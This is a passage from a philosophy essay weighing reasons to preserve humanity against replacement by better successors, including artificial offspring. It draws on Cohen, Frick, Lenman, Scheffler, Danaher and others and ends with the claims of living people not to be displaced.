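Bostrom and Ord's second version seems more threatening. A chemical in the water is about to dull everyone's mind, so doctors offer a permanent treatment that raises intelligence just enough to make up for it. Years later the chemical disappears, and people gradually become cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would then try to return to their original intelligence. So people who would have refused the treatment without the chemical were probably objecting to the change rather than to greater intelligence.

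A conservative can accept this result, since the cleverer people are now the valuable thing that exists. But the example shows that we can't infer from her preference which civilisation it would be better to have. A critic who thinks that is the only question will call her preference a bias. Cohen also calls it a bias, but disagrees with the critic about whether such a bias can be reasonable. The case of the screen suggests that it sometimes can, at least when the improvement is small.

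### Humanity as something to preserve

Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017) offers a reason not to replace humanity even with a much better successor. Many people think human extinction would be terrible but see no moral reason to create happy lives. According to the *Intuition of Neutrality*, adding a happy life makes the world neither better nor worse. If that is right, the loss of future happy lives can't be what makes extinction bad.

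Frick argues that humanity has final value and that the appropriate response is to sustain it. Someone who values tigers wants them to continue to exist, but needn't prefer ten million tigers to ten thousand. Similarly, Frick's reason to sustain humanity isn't a reason to have as many people as possible, so it doesn't follow that ten happy successors must be better than one human.

Frick bases humanity's value on what humans can do, such as reason, respond to moral considerations, make art and gain scientific knowledge. The successor considered in this section can do all of these things too. But a feature can make a thing valuable without making it replaceable by anything else that has the feature. A carved screen is valuable because of its carving, yet the existence of a better-carved one wouldn't justify throwing it away. Frick's view therefore rules out replacement only when combined with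 something like Cohen's conservatism, which explains why another civilisation with the same capacities isn't enough.

Neutrality about extra lives may let them offset real harms, a problem Frick discusses under the name of John Broome's "greediness objection". In the earlier example, the 100 last humans each lose 20 units of welfare through loneliness, while 1,000 happy successors come into existence. The loneliness is plainly bad. But if extra lives make the world neither better nor worse, and do so loosely enough to absorb small differences, the two changes together may also make the world neither better nor worse. A defender of humanity who adopts neutrality to prevent successors from outweighing us will not want it to offset the last humans' losses. She could avoid this by treating those losses as complaints that the creation of other beings can't cancel.

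The philosopher Jonathan Bennett combined the same two attitudes in 1978. He denied that the happiness of possible people was a reason to create them, but he hoped that humanity would continue. He felt that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon" (quoted in Knutzen 2023, *Unfinished Business*), because it has been exciting and some of its long-term endeavours aren't complete. Bennett called his attitude a "pro-humanity stand" and, as Knutzen reports, regarded it as unprincipled and a matter of personal preference. Nobody can refute such a preference, but Bennett can't expect it to persuade someone who would prefer the successor's story.

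Knutzen thinks there may be a real reason behind Bennett's feeling. Humans build on what earlier generations learned, and they have done most of their science very recently. What humans will be like in 200 years is a much more interesting question than what chimpanzees will be like. He argues that extinction would be bad because it would prevent some good further developments in culture, and his main example is science. Ensuring that nobody goes hungry is more urgent than launching another space probe, but the need to feed whoever exists is not a reason for there to be people. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be one.

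Knutzen's reason is similar to the case for putting human civilisation first because it inquires, and it has the same weakness. If what matters is that someone finishes the business, a wiser successor will finish it sooner. The reason favours humans only if it also matters who finishes. That may matter to us, as it matters to a climber near the summit that she gets there herself, rather than someone else arriving by helicopter. But a bystander has little reason to care which of them reaches it.

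### Whether it matters when humanity ends

James Lenman doubts that there is an impartial reason of this sort. In *On becoming extinct* (2002), he argues that it doesn't matter in itself when humanity disappears. It will disappear at some time, so we need to know why lasting a million more years would be better than lasting a thousand. The natural answer is that the longer future would contain more good lives, but people who accept neutrality can't give that answer. Nor does everything good improve by lasting longer, since few plays would be better with two extra acts.

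Shiller cites with approval Lenman's argument that the date of humanity's end doesn't matter in itself, but the argument gives him only limited support. If it is right, an early end is no better in itself than a late one, so the case for bringing the end forward still depends entirely on what the successors would gain.

Frick can reply that preserving something is different from adding up the years it lasts. A curator who knows that her paintings will eventually crumble still has reason to repair the gallery roof today, because the paintings exist, are valuable and are in her care. Lenman could ask what the repairs are for if no one will ever look at the paintings again. That is a fair question about paintings, whose value depends largely on being seen, but it has less force against preserving humanity, since human lives don't need spectators to be worthwhile.

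Lenman allows for ordinary reasons to want successors, such as wanting to leave behind something we value, but he thinks these reasons give way if those successors would suffer badly. The philosopher Toby Handfield similarly thinks the main reasons to prolong the species are partial ones, arising from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He thinks there may also be impartial reasons, but expects these eventually to favour hastening humanity's end. Our descendants would then face a conflict, possibly a tragic one, between what they owe to one another and what is best overall. If a better successor were available, people could face much the same conflict while humanity was still flourishing.

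### Work that depends on later people

The attachments and projects of living people may give them more reason to care about the future than they realise. In Samuel Scheffler's doomsday case, everyone else dies thirty days after you do, but your own life needn't be any shorter or more painful. If the news would still devastate you, you care about more than what you will live to see. But you might only be grieving for your children and friends, so Scheffler adds a second case, similar to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone on Earth has become infertile. Nobody dies early, but the people now alive will be the last.

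Scheffler expects that this, too, would cause widespread despair, even though the only people missing from the future would be strangers who will never exist. He infers that the value of many of our present activities depends on there being people after us. For example, a biologist may be working on a treatment that will reach patients only after she is dead. Even historians and number theorists usually write for readers and hope that someone will take their work further. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler says that humanity's survival matters more to us than our own in the specific sense that the imminent end of humanity would do more than the prospect of our own deaths to undermine our ability to care about other things.

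All this is conjecture about how people would feel, since nobody has lived through the infertility case. Some would surely go on playing chess and falling in love. Others might find that an evening with friends mattered more once there were no future generations to work for.

The philosopher Mark Johnston objects that Scheffler turns life into a Ponzi scheme, in which each generation relies on the next to pay for its meaning and the last can't pay. Whether the scheme collapses depends on how much of a life's value comes from later people. Suppose it is 40%, so that a generation's value is

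*m* = 0.6 + 0.4 × (the value of the next generation).

The last generation gets 0.6. The one before it gets 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, and the one before that gets about 0.94. A few generations further back, the loss is negligible. The failure at the end would carry back to the beginning only if *all* the value of a life came from later lives. Danaher likewise thinks the troubles of a distant generation are unlikely to remove the value of life in the present.

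Scheffler's argument therefore gives people now alive a strong reason to want successors, but it leaves open whether those successors must be human. He emphasises preserving what we value. Knutzen remarks that, on this account, there is no reason for culture to change except that some of us value progress. A non-human successor that cherished Bach and cricket might satisfy Scheffler's reason better than human descendants who had forgotten both.

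### Machines as the later people

Danaher uses the infertility case to argue that artificial offspring could be the later people we need. He thinks later beings must live roughly as we do, care about similar things and be willing to build on our knowledge and art. The infertility case suggests that they needn't be our own family, since we would also mourn the end of other people's family lines, and Danaher thinks they needn't share our genes either.

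To test this, he repeats the doomsday case, but the next generation now consists entirely of artificial beings with hopes like ours. A meteor or a computer virus will destroy them thirty days after you die. He expects us to feel much the same despair.

Perhaps we would, but the test doesn't show that we should be content with the exchange. A widow who has lost her wedding ring and wears a copy might be very upset to lose the copy too, but that doesn't mean she would have traded the ring for it. A better test of whether artificial offspring can take the place of human descendants would change the infertility case so that artificial children arrive as the human ones stop. Most people would probably be far less desperate than in Scheffler's version, since the biologist, for example, would have someone to leave her notes to. But many would still be sad that no more humans were coming. Danaher's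 test can't detect this sadness because the test begins after the humans have gone.

Danaher also says that the offspring shouldn't be superintelligent. Their abilities should be within the normal human range or slightly beyond it, so that they still care about our projects. This makes a vastly better successor much less suitable. Successors who never fall ill would have no use for the biologist's treatment, and if they could quickly repeat her life's work, they wouldn't need her notes either. She might then find her work as pointless as in the doomsday case, even though the universe would be full of brilliant scientists.

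He would reply that the pursuit of knowledge, the creation of art and the relief of suffering don't require a body that gets hungry or sick. That seems true of astronomy but not of oncology, which depends on there being bodies that get sick. He also sees an advantage in artificial beings' ability to survive long voyages in space, since they might continue our projects after the Earth becomes uninhabitable. He may be right that sturdier heirs would be more likely to preserve human culture. But he is content for people to keep having children alongside their artificial offspring, which would give Scheffler's biologist her successors without anyone having to give up on humanity.

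### Whether a few humans would be enough

Shiller's proposal to keep a token number of humans in small communities might satisfy any reason we have to preserve the species. He argues that if a species' existence is valuable, it probably doesn't matter whether the species has more members than that.

Frick is vulnerable to this, because his reason to sustain humanity doesn't specify how many people there should be. Whether a token population would satisfy it depends on what humanity is, and Frick leaves open what would count as its survival. *‘Humanity’*, which discusses his paper, suggests that people who speak of humanity don't usually mean just all living humans. They seem to mean something like a corporate entity, distinct from its members. If so, Shiller's communities would preserve *Homo sapiens* but not humanity, much as keeping two of a university's lecturers wouldn't preserve the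 university.

This defence requires enough humans to sustain a whole civilisation, but neither Cohen's reason nor Frick's requires humans to have most of the available resources. The parishioners can keep their screen while the next village puts up a better one. If there were room for both a flourishing human civilisation and a much larger civilisation of successors, anyone who wanted to deny the successors the rest of the galaxy would need a different argument.

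### The claims of people already here

Suppose a developer wants to pull down a street of good old houses and build better ones. A conservationist objects because she values the houses, and the tenants object because they live there. If the developer moves two of the houses to a museum, the conservationist may be partly satisfied, but the tenants won't be. If he lets the tenants stay until they die and then demolishes the street, they may have no complaint, but the conservationist will have lost all the houses she was trying to save.

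Cohen and Frick are in the conservationist's position, and people now alive are in the tenants'. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts views about human extinction in a way that fits this difference. On *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only insofar as the way it happens is bad, for example because people die in terror. *Further-loss views* add that extinction is also bad because something else of value is lost. *Pro-extinctionist* views hold that it would be better for humanity to end. People on all sides, including many who would welcome a peaceful end, can agree that killing everyone would be wrong.

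Living people have claims not to be killed, driven from their homes, or deprived of their livelihoods and their say in how they live, merely to make room for others who would do better. Keeping a token population does nothing to meet these claims, just as a family facing eviction would take no comfort in knowing that a few thousand strangers will always have somewhere to live. A large benefit to beings who don't yet exist is also a poor answer to them, even if it would be enough to overcome Cohen's bias. Because these claims don't depend on species, an artificial person who had settled among us would have them too, and so would the members of an established successor civilisation if someone proposed to replace them.

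But these claims belong to particular people and don't require that new people exist. If everyone lives out a good life and freely decides not to have children, as in the opening choice, no living person has been displaced, and only the conservationist has an objection.

The tenants' claims do protect humanity indirectly, though. Many people want children, and anyone forbidden to have them would have a serious complaint. Others could suffer even without a ban. If the residents of a village were told that they could stay for life but that the school would close and no newcomers could settle, they would lose much of their reason to repair the hall or plant an orchard. If Scheffler is right, a decision by a few governments or companies to phase humanity out could do the same to billions of people who never agreed to it.

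Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that even a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong those of our forebears who gave up life, limb and livelihood for the good of posterity, because extinction would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. This is plausible if nobody comes after us, but if a good successor does, it depends on what those forebears hoped for. A doctor who died testing a vaccine on herself might be either sorry or delighted that no one would ever need it again. A woman who crossed an ocean so that her great-grandchildren could own a farm would probably not consider machines an adequate substitute.

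Preserving humanity may also conflict with respecting the people who make it up. Suppose that, without any pressure, too few people want children for human civilisation to last. Cohen and Frick can say that something valuable is about to disappear, ask people to reconsider, and support funding for nurseries. But humanity's value wouldn't entitle anyone to make a woman bear a child, just as a museum's reason to save a painting doesn't entitle it to conscript restorers.
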